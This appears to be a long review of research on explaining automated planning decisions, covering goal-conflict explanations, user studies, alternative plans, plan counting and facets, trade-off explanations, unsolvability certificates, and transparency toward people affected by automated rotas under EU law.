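- In Parent's Afternoon, a parent drives family members to activities such as soccer training and a music lesson, and also has to go shopping. Everyone must arrive on time, and the car has limited space. One of the properties is that Grandma and a friend are never in the car together.
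- In Rovers, a Mars rover takes images and soil samples and uploads the data. It has limited power and storage, and it can upload only at certain times.

The table shows the p-values for the difference in average points between the two groups. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

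| Task | Properties | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The group with explanations had the higher average throughout all three tasks. In Parent's Afternoon, its lead was significant from the start. In Transport, both groups made similar progress at first, but the group without explanations stopped improving sooner. In Rovers, the group with explanations started faster and the other group caught up.

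With 50 people in each group, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, which would put the average participant with explanations ahead of roughly 70% of those without. That is a useful benefit, but the researchers had adjusted the tasks to make any benefit easier to detect. They used small trial runs to find tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and they mostly avoided conflicts between two properties, which people can spot and remember without help. The benefit could be smaller in tasks that weren't selected this way.

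#### Why was there no clear benefit in Rovers?

Eifler and colleagues attribute the Rovers result to the task's difficulty. Rovers had far more conflicts than the other tasks and combined limited resources with time windows. People who had already used the tool in an earlier task did better in Rovers than newcomers. The advantage of explanations was also larger among these returning participants, but it was still not significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

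They conclude that people need experience with the tool to handle such a task. This is plausible, but returning participants had chosen to come back, so they may have been more capable or motivated from the start.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of practice and task, because the researchers always ran Transport first, then Parent's Afternoon and then Rovers. In the 2021 sample, 30 of the 40 people in Parent's Afternoon had already done Transport, so the strong result there may be partly due to practice and not only to the familiar setting. The three results are not independent, since fewer than 200 people produced the 300 runs.

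#### The participants who asked no questions

A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question. This removed a quarter of first-time users. The group without explanations had no equivalent filter, so its least engaged members were more likely to stay in the data. In the 2021 sample for Transport, the researchers excluded nine of 29 people with explanations but only two of 22 without.

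By a rough calculation, if the excluded people had scored as well as the average person without explanations, including them would reduce the advantage in Transport from about 0.5 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would still be just significant. If they had scored noticeably worse, the result would no longer be significant. For the advantage to disappear, they would have to score about 1.5 standard deviations below the average of the group without explanations, which seems unlikely for a quarter of the users.

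The later tasks probably share some of this bias, because many of their participants had already passed the filter in Transport. A fairer analysis would compare everyone who had access to explanations with everyone who did not, whether or not they asked anything. Until then, we can trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

### A chat compared with fixed questions

Fouilhé and colleagues later tested whether people do better when they can put their questions to a language model. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* describes the pilot, and the 2026 paper describes the main study. In both experiments, one group used the chat and the other chose from a menu of fixed questions with template answers.

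| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, chat | 36 | 66 |
| Participants, fixed questions | 34 | 65 |
| Goals | 15 | 19 |
| Minimal conflicts | 35 | 224 |
| Minimal corrections | 19 | 313 |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reached the maximum, chat | 61% | 15% |
| Reached the maximum, fixed questions | 68% | 14% |
| Average number of questions, chat | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| Average number of questions, fixed questions | 10.5 | 22.8 |

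The main study used a larger version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 activities for a parent and two children, Alice and Bob. Each activity has a fixed time and place, and only the parent can drive. The activities are worth 37 points in total, but the best feasible combination is worth 27 and leaves out six activities: Alice and Bob each hanging out with friends, and the parent's shopping, dinner, hairdresser's appointment and drink with friends.

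The drink is worth three points, and no other activity is worth more. A participant who starts with the most valuable activities will therefore include it and have to drop it later to reach the maximum score. Starting with the most valuable properties was a common strategy in the 2022 experiment, where 19% of participants' descriptions of their approach mentioned it.

#### Almost identical scores

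The chat group averaged 20.8 points and the fixed-question group 20.5, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 4.4. Given this spread, the true difference plausibly lies between 1.2 points in favour of the fixed questions and 1.8 points in favour of the chat. A large advantage for either interface is therefore unlikely, at least in this task. Both groups spent about 14 minutes on the task.

The chat group's points rose slightly faster per round of planning, but the difference was not significant, and the groups did not differ when progress was measured by time. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that each round may have taken longer because people were talking to the chat. Needing fewer rounds could still be an advantage in applications where computing each plan is slow.

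The study had no group without explanations, because Fouilhé and colleagues considered the 2022 experiment sufficient evidence that explanations help. But the 2022 version of the parent's afternoon had only 25 conflicts, compared with 224 here. The fixed-question interface lists every conflict relevant to a question, so it may well be less useful with so many. Without a group that had no explanations, we can't tell from the scores whether both interfaces helped equally or neither helped.

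#### How the chat became more popular

In the pilot, chat users mostly asked why there was no plan. Some complained about having to formulate and type their questions, and about waiting for answers, which took about five seconds on average. The group with fixed questions had slightly but not significantly higher scores throughout, and needed significantly fewer rounds to approach the maximum. It also rated the questions as more helpful for improving a plan.

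The ratings reversed in the main study, where chat users rated the interface significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. The obvious difference is that the chat now suggested questions, but the main study also used a newer language model and a much harder task, so the suggestions may not be the only reason.

### Do people who ask more questions choose better plans?

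Among chat users in the main study, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.328). The number of questions accounts for about 11% of the variation in their scores. The group with fixed questions showed no significant correlation (r = −0.160). Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the benefits of asking questions add up better in the chat.

The correlation does not show that asking questions raised scores, because participants chose how many to ask. Those who were keen to earn the bonus probably asked more questions and also tried more combinations, and those who were good at such puzzles may have done the same. Causation could also run the other way, if participants who had found a promising plan asked more questions to improve it.

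Fouilhé and colleagues also calculated the correlation for the number of questions per round, which was weaker but still significant (r = 0.254). This makes it less likely that the result only reflects people completing more rounds, but it does not account for differences in motivation or ability. Researchers could test whether asking questions helps by randomly assigning participants different question limits, such as five or 20. The 2022 experiment randomly decided who could ask questions at all, so it is better evidence than any of these correlations.

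The pattern is also probably not specific to the chat. Eifler and colleagues' 2021 workshop paper, which used an interface without a language model, reports correlations of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the three tasks. None was significant with only 20 people per task, but they are about as strong as the correlation in the chat group. Question counts are also not directly comparable between the two interfaces, since a single chat question can cover many goals.

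#### Two incompatible question counts

The 2026 paper's figures for the number of questions appear inconsistent. An average of 11.4 questions for 66 chat users makes about 750, but the paper also reports a total of 1,679 questions from the same group, or about 25 per person. The total most likely includes the practice task, in which participants had up to ten minutes to try out the interface. It might also include questions from people whom the researchers later excluded.

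The pilot has a similar discrepancy. Its 36 participants asked an average of 2.5 questions each, which makes 90, but the reported total is 134. Neither paper explains the difference. The averages are therefore the better guide to what people did in the main task. Chat users took 62% of their questions from the suggestions, but this figure is based on the larger total, so it probably covers both practice and the main task.

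### Did people understand the plan space better?

The explanations are meant to help users understand which properties can go together. Eifler and colleagues infer from the higher scores that the explanations did so, but participants could also have scored higher by following each answer without understanding the conflicts in general. To test this directly, researchers could remove the tool and ask participants which new combinations of properties are feasible. None of these experiments included such a test.

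The closest measure comes from the 2021 study, which asked participants how confident they were that they knew which properties could be achieved together. Participants who were given explanations were only slightly more confident than the others, and even a large difference in confidence would not have shown that they were right.

Some participants misunderstood the answers. Three asked whether satisfying one property rules out just one of the other properties in a conflict or all of them. The workshop paper states that it rules out all of them because the conflicts are minimal. As worded, this is wrong, because giving up any one of the others is enough. In the conflict among three packages, a user who followed the paper would give up two packages instead of one.

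#### Satisfaction is a separate question

In the 2022 experiment, people with explanations tended to be more satisfied with their results, but only one of the four comparisons was significant (p = 0.02). They rated the explanations' helpfulness 6 out of 7 on average. That rating probably overstates how helpful a typical user would find them, because the researchers excluded people who hadn't asked any questions.

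The chat experiments show why such ratings cannot replace a measure of performance. Users preferred the fixed questions in the pilot and the chat in the main study, at least on some items, but neither group chose significantly better plans in either experiment.

Participants' comments suggest that conflict explanations answer a question people naturally have. When Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had not received explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% of the answers mentioned dependencies between properties, and 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for the other to collect. A list of conflicts does not explain these rules, and a user who has misunderstood them may find the conflicts baffling.

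### Would the results hold for real planning decisions?

The case for conflict explanations is based on the assumption that users cannot easily put numbers on their goals, but in every experiment the researchers supplied the numbers. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption, but they needed to give participants a reason to prefer one plan to another. The experiments therefore test whether explanations help people solve an optimisation problem that a planner could solve by itself, but not whether they help people work out what they want.

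Testing this would require participants who care about the outcome. Eifler and Hoffmann mention students choosing next term's courses as one possibility. Researchers could record whether the explanations led students to change their priorities, and ask some weeks later whether they were still happy with their choice. The participants in the 2026 study were even further from making such a decision, because the interface showed them only which goals each plan achieved, not the plan itself.

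None of these experiments measured how well professional planners did with the explanations. In the 2021 paper, Eifler and colleagues write that NASA employees would have been the perfect participants for the Rovers task, but that they couldn't use them for administrative reasons. Fouilhé and colleagues took their question types from interviews with future users, but tested the answers on lay people. They mention in the pilot paper that some expert users tried the chat and made good use of it, but they give no numbers and don't compare the experts' plans with anyone else's.

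Professionals could benefit more than crowd workers, many of whom stopped once they had earned the first bonus, at 60% of the points. Someone planning a real mission would have good reason to keep looking for a better plan. But people who plan rover activities every day already know many of the conflicts, so they might learn little from the explanations. It would be useful to first ask them which combinations they believe are impossible, and then check how often the explanations correct those beliefs.

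## What do other descriptions of the plan space show that exclusions do not?

In the truck task with four properties, the first three concern the roads that T0 and T1 use, and the fourth is that one truck delivers both P0 and P1. The minimal conflicts, {2,3} and {1,2,4}, determine which of these properties can hold together. They don't show what the trucks would do, how many plans there are or how much fuel each plan would use. Other descriptions of the plan space supply some of this information, but each has its own gaps.

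### Showing one alternative plan

The most direct answer to "why does the plan not do p?" is a plan that does p. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that produces such plans. It turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the task and runs the same planner again. The interface then shows the old and new plans side by side and highlights the differences. The user can question the new plan in turn, which adds more constraints.

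In a study of what people ask about plans, 15 participants watched animations of three plans. They asked 168 questions, 89.9% of them about why the planner made one choice rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan contains a certain action. Only 17 questions were about why it leaves an action out. Exclusions can answer both types, because "the plan does not use this action" is also a plan property, but someone has to add that property to the list first.

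Suppose the current truck plan satisfies properties 1, 3 and 4, and the user asks for property 2. The tool forbids T0's drives between L0 and L1, and the planner might return a plan that satisfies 2 and 4. The user can see T1's new route and work out how much fuel each truck has left, but they cannot see that another plan keeps property 1 instead of property 4. The planner may also return a plan that satisfies neither 1 nor 4, because the request did not include them.

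#### Differences that have nothing to do with the request

In the paper's warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets in about 20 minutes. A user asks why Tom does not set up a certain shelf at least eight minutes later. The new plan, which meets this request, gives a useful explanation: Tom gets in Jerry's way, and the job takes 7.5 minutes longer. But the new plan also starts with Jerry setting up a different shelf, which has nothing to do with the request and on which neither robot ever puts a pallet.

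The requested action can be just as pointless. When a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, Tom sets it up in the new plan and then continues much as before, three minutes later. Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, immediately picks it up again and delivers it. This satisfies the requirement but is probably not what the user had in mind.

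An exclusion avoids this problem because it covers every plan. In the truck task, every plan with property 2 lacks property 3, but whether it also lacks property 1 depends on which plan the planner finds. Comparing the two plans would show that both properties are lost, but not that only the loss of property 3 is unavoidable.

#### What the experiments found

An alternative plan can also be better than the original, since planners often return suboptimal plans. In one crate-stacking task, adding a constraint led the planner to a plan that took about 171 time units instead of 256. A user would not learn about the faster plan from conflicts unless they had listed a suitable limit on duration.

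With randomly generated questions, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every task. However, the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 modified tasks. In such cases, Krarup and colleagues report only the failure, so the user doesn't know whether the request is impossible or just difficult, which an exact exclusion would settle.

They also tested the tool on 20 people. Both groups saw alternative plans, but only one saw the highlighted differences and costs. That group gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other. The study therefore supports highlighting the differences, but does not show whether alternative plans help. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, seems to have been calculated as if several ratings from the same person were independent, which overstates the certainty. Some participants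 who saw the highlighting still wanted reasons, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

*RADAR-X* (2020) combines alternative plans with conflicts. The user proposes several actions for a firefighting plan, and the program looks for sets of these actions that cannot all appear in one plan. For example, sending small engines from one station conflicts with sending big engines from another, because the model allows the big engines to be sent only if no engines are out yet. The user drops an action from each conflicting set, and the planner builds a plan around the rest.

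### Counting plans and narrowing them down

Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, calculate how many plans meet a given condition, such as a combination of properties. They consider only plans with at most ℓ actions, and define the share of plans that satisfy a condition Q as:

P(Q) = (plans of length at most ℓ that satisfy Q) / (all plans of length at most ℓ)

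In the truck task, this might show that thousands of plans satisfy {1,3,4} but only a few satisfy {2,4}. A user who expects delays or road closures might prefer {1,3,4}, because it probably leaves more ways to change the plan later. However, a property that few plans satisfy is not necessarily hard to achieve, because the planner can enforce it.

Counts also reflect differences between plans that users may not care about. In the small delivery task, where one truck takes packages x and y to C, there are four plans with six actions, because the truck can load and unload the packages in either order. With three packages, there would be 36 plans with eight actions. Raising the length limit adds more plans, many of them with pointless detours.

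Their tool, Planalyst, translates the task into a logical formula that has exactly one solution for each plan. It then converts the formula into a form that makes counting the solutions fast. Speck and colleagues compared it with two planners that list the plans one by one, K* and SymK, on 1,094 competition tasks with a 30-minute limit. The table shows how many tasks each could count all the plans for:

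| Maximum plan length | Planalyst | K* | SymK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known length | 335 | 351 | 309 |
| 1.5 times that length | 170 | 112 | 91 |

Planalyst's advantage grows with the number of plans, which exceeded 10²¹ in some tasks. But at the higher limit it solved only 16% of the tasks.

#### Actions that some plans contain and others do not

An approach that takes less computation is to identify facets, which are actions that appear in some plans but not others. In an example from Speck and colleagues, a researcher must wake up, go to a conference and give a talk, and may get ready first. Getting ready is a facet because it is optional, but waking up is not because every plan includes it. For plans of limited length, identifying a facet is NP-complete, while counting the plans is #P-complete, which is probably much harder.

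Users can enforce or forbid one facet at a time until few plans remain. To help them choose, the program can calculate the significance of an action o, which is the share of facets that disappear if the user enforces it:

S(o) = (|F| − |F[o]|) / |F|

Here F is the current set of facets and F[o] is the set that remains after enforcing o.

*Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents PlanPilot, a tool built on this idea. The demonstration task is to stack four blocks in at most 12 actions. It has 18,697 plans and 360 facets, counting the same action at different steps separately. If the user requires the plan to start by picking up block A, 1,469 plans and 242 facets remain. Also requiring it to put down block C at step 7 leaves 25 plans, few enough to read.

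They suggest treating soft goals as facets too. In the truck task, all four properties are facets at first, because each holds in some plans and fails in others. The minimal conflicts and maximal solvable sets are enough to work out most of what happens when the user enforces one:

| Enforced property | Becomes impossible | Remains open | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2, 3, 4 | 25% |
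| 2 | 3 | 1, 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 4, unless 3 guarantees them | at least 50% |
| 4 | none | 1, 2, 3 | 25% |

Facets can show that one property guarantees others, which the minimal conflicts do not reveal. The entry for property 3 gives an example. If every plan with property 3 also satisfies properties 1 and 4, those two are no longer facets once the user enforces 3.

However, facets can hide conflicts. A user who enforces property 4 and then property 2 finds that property 1 is no longer available, but had no warning that the three conflict. Facets for single actions can hide even more. If T0 stays off its road, T1 must use the road between L1 and L2. If some plans have T1 drive it only in one direction and others only in the opposite direction, neither drive is in every plan. Both drives then remain facets, and the user cannot see that every plan needs one of them.

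#### Facets at Airbus

Gnad and colleagues applied PlanPilot to an Airbus logistics problem in which aircraft parts move between cargo planes, storage racks and production lines. An engineer might ask why a part goes on rack A instead of rack B. PlanPilot keeps the plan up to that point and checks whether loading the part on rack B is a facet. If it is, PlanPilot can also count the remaining plans to show how much room is left for later changes.

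One experiment tested tools for describing all the optimal plans of 31 tasks, each with one optimal plan already known. Within 30 minutes, K* listed every optimal plan for only two of these tasks, and SymK did so for none. PlanPilot could list the facets for more tasks than any of the tools could count or list the plans for.

It has not yet been tested whether facets help people choose better plans. *LLMs for textual plan space explanation in PlanPilot* (2026) reports a user study of a language-model interface to PlanPilot. Participants found the interface considerably easier to use than PlanPilot itself, but the study compared two ways of operating the same system.

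### Explaining the trade-offs behind a plan

When users care about quantities such as time or fuel, an explanation can show how much of one the planner gave up for another. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that should cross a building quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The planner combines these objectives into a weighted sum and finds the policy that minimizes it.

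The program then looks for up to three non-dominated alternatives, each of which noticeably improves one objective while worsening the others as little as possible. The explanation compares each alternative with the chosen policy. For example, the planner might have rejected a route that is five minutes faster because the time saved was not worth an increase of 0.4 in the expected number of collisions.

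This reveals something about the planner's priorities. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the weights must satisfy:

5 · k_time ≤ 0.4 · k_collision

The planner therefore treats one collision as at least as bad as a delay of 12.5 minutes. A user who would accept a collision to save ten minutes can tell that the planner's priorities differ from theirs. Exclusions cannot show this, because they do not depend on the planner's priorities.

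#### What yes-or-no properties lose

In the truck task, this method would need measured objectives, such as total fuel and the number of trips on each road. The user might then learn that keeping T0 off its road takes two more units of fuel and adds one trip by T1 between L1 and L2. The conflict {2,3} shows only that T1 has to use that road, not how often, because one trip violates property 3 just as much as ten do.

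Thresholds for time or risk have the same problem. Suppose one route takes 15 minutes with 0.8 expected collisions, and the only other route takes 10 minutes with 1.2. A user who asks for at most 12 minutes and at most 1.0 expected collisions learns that these limits conflict, but not that allowing three more minutes would resolve the conflict. The user would get the same answer if the slower route took an hour. Adding more thresholds gives a more precise picture, but also creates more combinations to test.

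Yes-or-no properties have the advantage of needing no weights. They also suit wishes that have no natural unit, such as "the same truck delivers P0 and P1."

#### Can people tell whether a plan suits them?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 crowd workers. Each participant was given a set of preferences expressed in dollars, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available given those preferences. Everyone saw the plan and its measured consequences, but only half also saw the explanations with alternatives.

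The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also says that participants with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probabilities. According to its statistical model, the explanations raised a typical participant's chance of being right from about 68% to 89% when the plan matched the preferences, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not.

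The effect is large, and noticing that a planner has the wrong priorities is an important skill. But participants who saw the alternatives could calculate and compare the total cost of each, which the others could not do without finding routes themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen alternatives help people who already have exact preferences, but not whether they help people who are still working out what they want.

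### Showing a small set of different plans

A program can show the user several plans to choose from instead of explaining one. Gnad and colleagues point out that many of the best plans are very similar, so listing them rarely works. In the truck task, the three shortest plans might differ only in the order in which a truck loads its packages.

*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* suggests a way to avoid such near-duplicates. It deals with diagnosing faulty systems, where many sequences of events may fit the observations. The method groups sequences that differ only in irrelevant ways, ranks the groups, and returns the most preferred groups that fit. A similar method could group plans that satisfy the same properties and prefer groups that satisfy more of them. The truck user would then see three plans, one each for {1,3,4}, {2,4} and {1,2}.

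The groups can also reflect the order of events. In a power network, for example, a circuit breaker opening may explain a later voltage drop but not an earlier one. A user may also care which package arrives first. Exclusions can express this too, but only if someone lists a property such as "P0 arrives before P1". Grouping plans by delivery order reveals such differences without anyone naming a pair of packages.

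The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly. Three packages can arrive in six orders, so showing each of the three combinations in every order could take up to 18 plans. If the groups also depend on how often something happens, there can be infinitely many, and the search needs further conditions to guarantee that it ends.

Sets of non-dominated plans can also become too long to read. *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes follow-up work that uses machine learning to summarise the trade-offs, for instance by finding the decisions that matter most. Generating these sets of plans can also take a lot of computation, as the experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues showed. Evidence on how people use sets of plans is scarce, and the closest experiment, by Viappiani and colleagues, involved catalogue items.

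### Which description suits which question?

No experiment has compared these descriptions directly, and the existing studies measured different things, from satisfaction to the quality of the chosen plan. The following matches are therefore based mainly on what information each description contains:

| The user's question | Most suitable description |
|---|---|
| What must I give up to get this? | Exclusions |
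| What would a plan with this look like? | One alternative plan |
| How much choice do I have left? | Plan counts, or facets if counting takes too long |
| Why this plan and not a faster or safer one? | Measured trade-offs |
| What are my main options? | One plan for each maximal solvable set |

Eifler and Hoffmann's tool already pairs exclusions with example plans, although it shows only one plan per round. The conflicts show that a truck user who wants property 2 can also keep either property 1 or property 4, so a program could compute one plan for {1,2} and one for {2,4}, and show the fuel use of each. After choosing between them, the user could use facets to settle the remaining details, such as the order of deliveries. Leaving facets until last also suits the algorithms, since PlanPilot could list the facets in many more of the Airbus tasks once 30% of the plan's steps were fixed.

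The example plans could still contain irrelevant differences, like the shelf that Jerry sets up for no reason. PlanPilot can partly avoid this when it tests an alternative action by keeping all later actions of the original plan that do not directly conflict with the change. Most of the remaining differences should then follow from what the user asked for.

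## How far do exclusions make an automated decision transparent?

People may have to live with a plan even though they had no say in building the model behind it. An exclusion gives them precise but limited information. It means that no plan in this model, with these limits and listed properties, has all the properties in question.

A small staffing example shows why those qualifications matter. A delivery firm has three drivers, Nadia, Omar and Pia, and runs two routes on Saturday, each needing its own driver. Nadia and Omar have both asked for the day off, but at most one of them can have it because Pia cannot drive both routes. If running both routes is a hard goal, the only minimal conflict is {Nadia off, Omar off}.

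Exclusions show which options were available, but not why the planner chose one over another. Suppose Nadia and Omar both request the same day off, and the rota gives it to Omar. When Nadia asks why she has to work, the tool's explanation is that otherwise Omar would have to. This is true, but it explains only why one of the two requests had to fail. The planner may have chosen between them at random, or because Nadia lives nearer the depot, or because of her sickness record, and the exclusion would be the same in each case.

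### How the answer can mislead

The model may be wrong. If Quentin from the warehouse has just got his driving licence but the firm has not updated its records, he and Pia could run both routes, and the conflict would not exist. An error can also hide a conflict. If Pia is ill but the model still counts her as available, the tool will report that Nadia or Omar can have the day off when neither can. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge in their first 2020 paper that models are often approximate, which is one reason they want people to inspect the plans.

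Whoever chooses the properties decides which drawbacks can appear in an answer, and they may leave out something important. If Omar works this Saturday, it will be his tenth day in a row, but nobody listed "no driver works more than six days in a row". The answer therefore understates the drawbacks of giving Nadia the day off.

Another problem is that hard goals and limits never appear in a conflict. Running two routes on Saturday is the manager's decision, but the model treats it as fixed, so the conflict {Nadia off, Omar off} makes the drivers look like the only obstacles to each other. If the manager had listed "both routes run" as a soft goal, with nothing else about the firm changed, the minimal conflict would have been {Nadia off, Omar off, both routes run}. The drivers could then see that they could both stay at home if the firm ran only one route.

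On a real rota with dozens of drivers, the search may also run out of time. Nadia and Omar might both be able to have the day off if six colleagues swapped shifts, but the program might stop before finding that rota. An accurate answer would then be "no such rota found in 30 minutes", which gives Nadia a reason to ask for a longer search.

Finally, a program may mistranslate between ordinary language and formulas. The tool by Fouilhé and colleagues uses language models to translate the user's goals, the questions and the answers. If "Saturday off" becomes "no shift starts on Saturday", Saturday counts as a day off even when a night shift runs from Friday evening to Saturday morning. The answer might also read "you can't have Saturday off because Omar has it", which suggests that Omar's request took priority, although the conflict is symmetric and gives neither request priority.

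### How to check that something is impossible

A plan proves that a combination of properties is possible, because a simple program can execute its steps and check the result. When a planner reports that no plan exists, there is nothing to execute, so a bug could easily go unnoticed. The planner can support its report with a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states that meets three conditions:

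1. The set contains the initial state.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

A plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, which the third condition rules out. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states meets the conditions. That set can be enormous, so the planner describes it with a logical formula or a decision diagram. The certificate may instead use a larger set that includes unreachable states, if that set has a shorter description.

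In oversubscription planning, the obstacle is often the budget, so the certificate has to account for costs. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) does this by using a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. The second condition is then that no pair in the set has both a goal state and a cost below a given bound.

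The delivery task with one truck and packages x and y is small enough to do this by hand. The truck drives from A to B and from B to C, both packages start at B, every action costs one unit, and the budget is four. To measure progress, give the truck 0 points at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. Give each package 0 points at A or B, 1 on the truck and 2 at C. The certificate is the set of all pairs in which the cost is at least the total number of points and no package is at C unless the truck is there too. It meets the conditions for the following reasons:

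- At the start, the cost and the points are both 0, and no package is at C.
- Every action adds one unit of cost and at most one point. A package can reach C only when the truck unloads it there, and the truck cannot leave C.
- If both packages are at C, so is the truck. That makes 6 points, so the cost is at least 6.

Delivering both packages therefore exceeds the budget of four. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how the planner searched. Dold and colleagues write such arguments as linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, so existing proof checkers can process them.

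#### Checking a whole list of conflicts

A complete list of minimal conflicts also implies that every combination containing none of them is feasible, and proving that requires plans. For the truck task with four properties, plans for {1,3,4}, {2,4} and {1,2} prove that 11 combinations are feasible, and certificates for {2,3} and {1,2,4} prove that the other five are not. For the 19-goal task used by Fouilhé and colleagues, 313 plans and 224 certificates would show which of the 524,288 combinations are feasible.

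Symbolic search could reduce the computation further, because its decision diagram of the reachable states could serve for every conflict. If the diagram also records the cost so far, it contains the initial state and no action within the cost limit leads out of it. The checker could verify these two facts once, then confirm for each conflict that no state in the diagram satisfies both the conflict's properties and the hard goals. Eriksson and colleagues show that symbolic search can produce such certificates, but existing tools for conflict explanations do not use them.

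### How practical certificates are

Certificates are already practical for many classical tasks. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaces the single set of states used in an older kind of certificate with a proof built from small steps. Each step shows that no plan can pass through a certain set of states, and later steps can combine these results even if they come from different planning methods. One proof took 60 KiB, while the older kind of certificate took 19.2 GiB.

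The table shows the results from both papers on about 700 unsolvable tasks. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours. Merge-and-shrink estimates costs from a simplified version of the task.

| Planner | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax, 2017 | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| hmax, 2018 | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| Merge-and-shrink, 2017 | 223 | 191 | 155 |
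| Merge-and-shrink, 2018 | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| Clause learning, 2018 | 385 | 386 | 383 |

The clause-learning result is encouraging for conflict explanations, because Eifler and colleagues used the same technique in 2020 to recognise dead ends. It also shows why proofs are worth checking. The checker at first rejected the proofs from two domains. The planner's code turned out to use a stronger method of detecting dead ends than its developers had published, and the proofs passed once they included the missing facts.

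Planning is still behind other fields in this respect. According to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), the main tracks of the annual competition for solvers of logical formulas have required proofs for several years. When Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2020) presented *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, the public checker for planning certificates supported only a basic planning language. For certificates that include costs, Dold and colleagues show analytically that proof logging slows the planner by at most a constant factor if the planner estimates costs from a simplified version of the task. With the hmax estimate, the extra work for each state can grow with the number of actions times the number of state variables. Certificates can also be exponentially long in the worst case.

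Tasks with explicit time are harder. The verified program in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* proved 75 of 397 test tasks unsolvable within 30 minutes each, while the best unverified program proved 146. Users still have to trust several unverified parts, including the program that reads the task and the one that fills in its concrete objects. AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the program to quantities such as battery levels. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so verified checkers for richer tasks may soon take much less work to build.

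A developer can also prove the planner correct instead of certifying each answer. *LeanPlan* (2026) searches for the lowest-cost plan, guided by cost estimates that language models write. Proofs in the proof assistant Lean show that these estimates never exceed the true cost. If such a planner finds that the lowest-cost plan for a combination of properties exceeds the budget, the combination is infeasible.

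All of this guards against errors in the search, but a certificate would not show that Quentin's driving licence is missing from the records. For constraint problems, *PBLean* (2026), a tool that checks solvers' proofs in Lean, addresses part of this gap by also proving that the constraints correctly encode a formal statement of the original problem. That statement can still be wrong, and *RPX* (2026), which certifies rewritten optimisation models, likewise leaves the translation from ordinary language to a separate check. Sarwar and Ray point out that certificates also do not help people understand why a task has no plan.

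### Operators and the people affected

The existing tools are designed for operators, who can change what they ask for. A manager who learns that Nadia and Omar cannot both have Saturday off can refuse one request, cancel a route or hire a temporary driver. The answer "because then you would have to give up q" is useful to the manager because the manager can choose to give up q.

Nadia, by contrast, can't give up Omar's day off or change the hard goals. If she wants to object, she will probably ask who decided that two routes must run, whether the firm considered a temporary driver, and why Omar's request won. She can't learn any of this from the conflict. It might even discourage her from asking, because "no rota allows both" makes the outcome sound unavoidable.

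The firm could narrow this gap by turning each limit that somebody chose into a soft goal and naming the person who chose it. The conflict would then include "both routes run (depot manager)". The firm could also report a constraint relaxation that would resolve the conflict, such as adding one temporary driver. Adding soft goals makes the computation harder and the list of conflicts longer, and the firm may not want to invite the debate.

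Certificates could help if Nadia's union suspects the firm of inventing the impossibility. But the union would also need to inspect the model, because a certificate would pass the check even if the model left out available drivers.

### What EU law requires

On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what a company must do in practice to explain an automated decision to the person affected. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information.

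The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen, requires a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The court's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to contest the decision. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, and considered handing over an algorithm insufficient.

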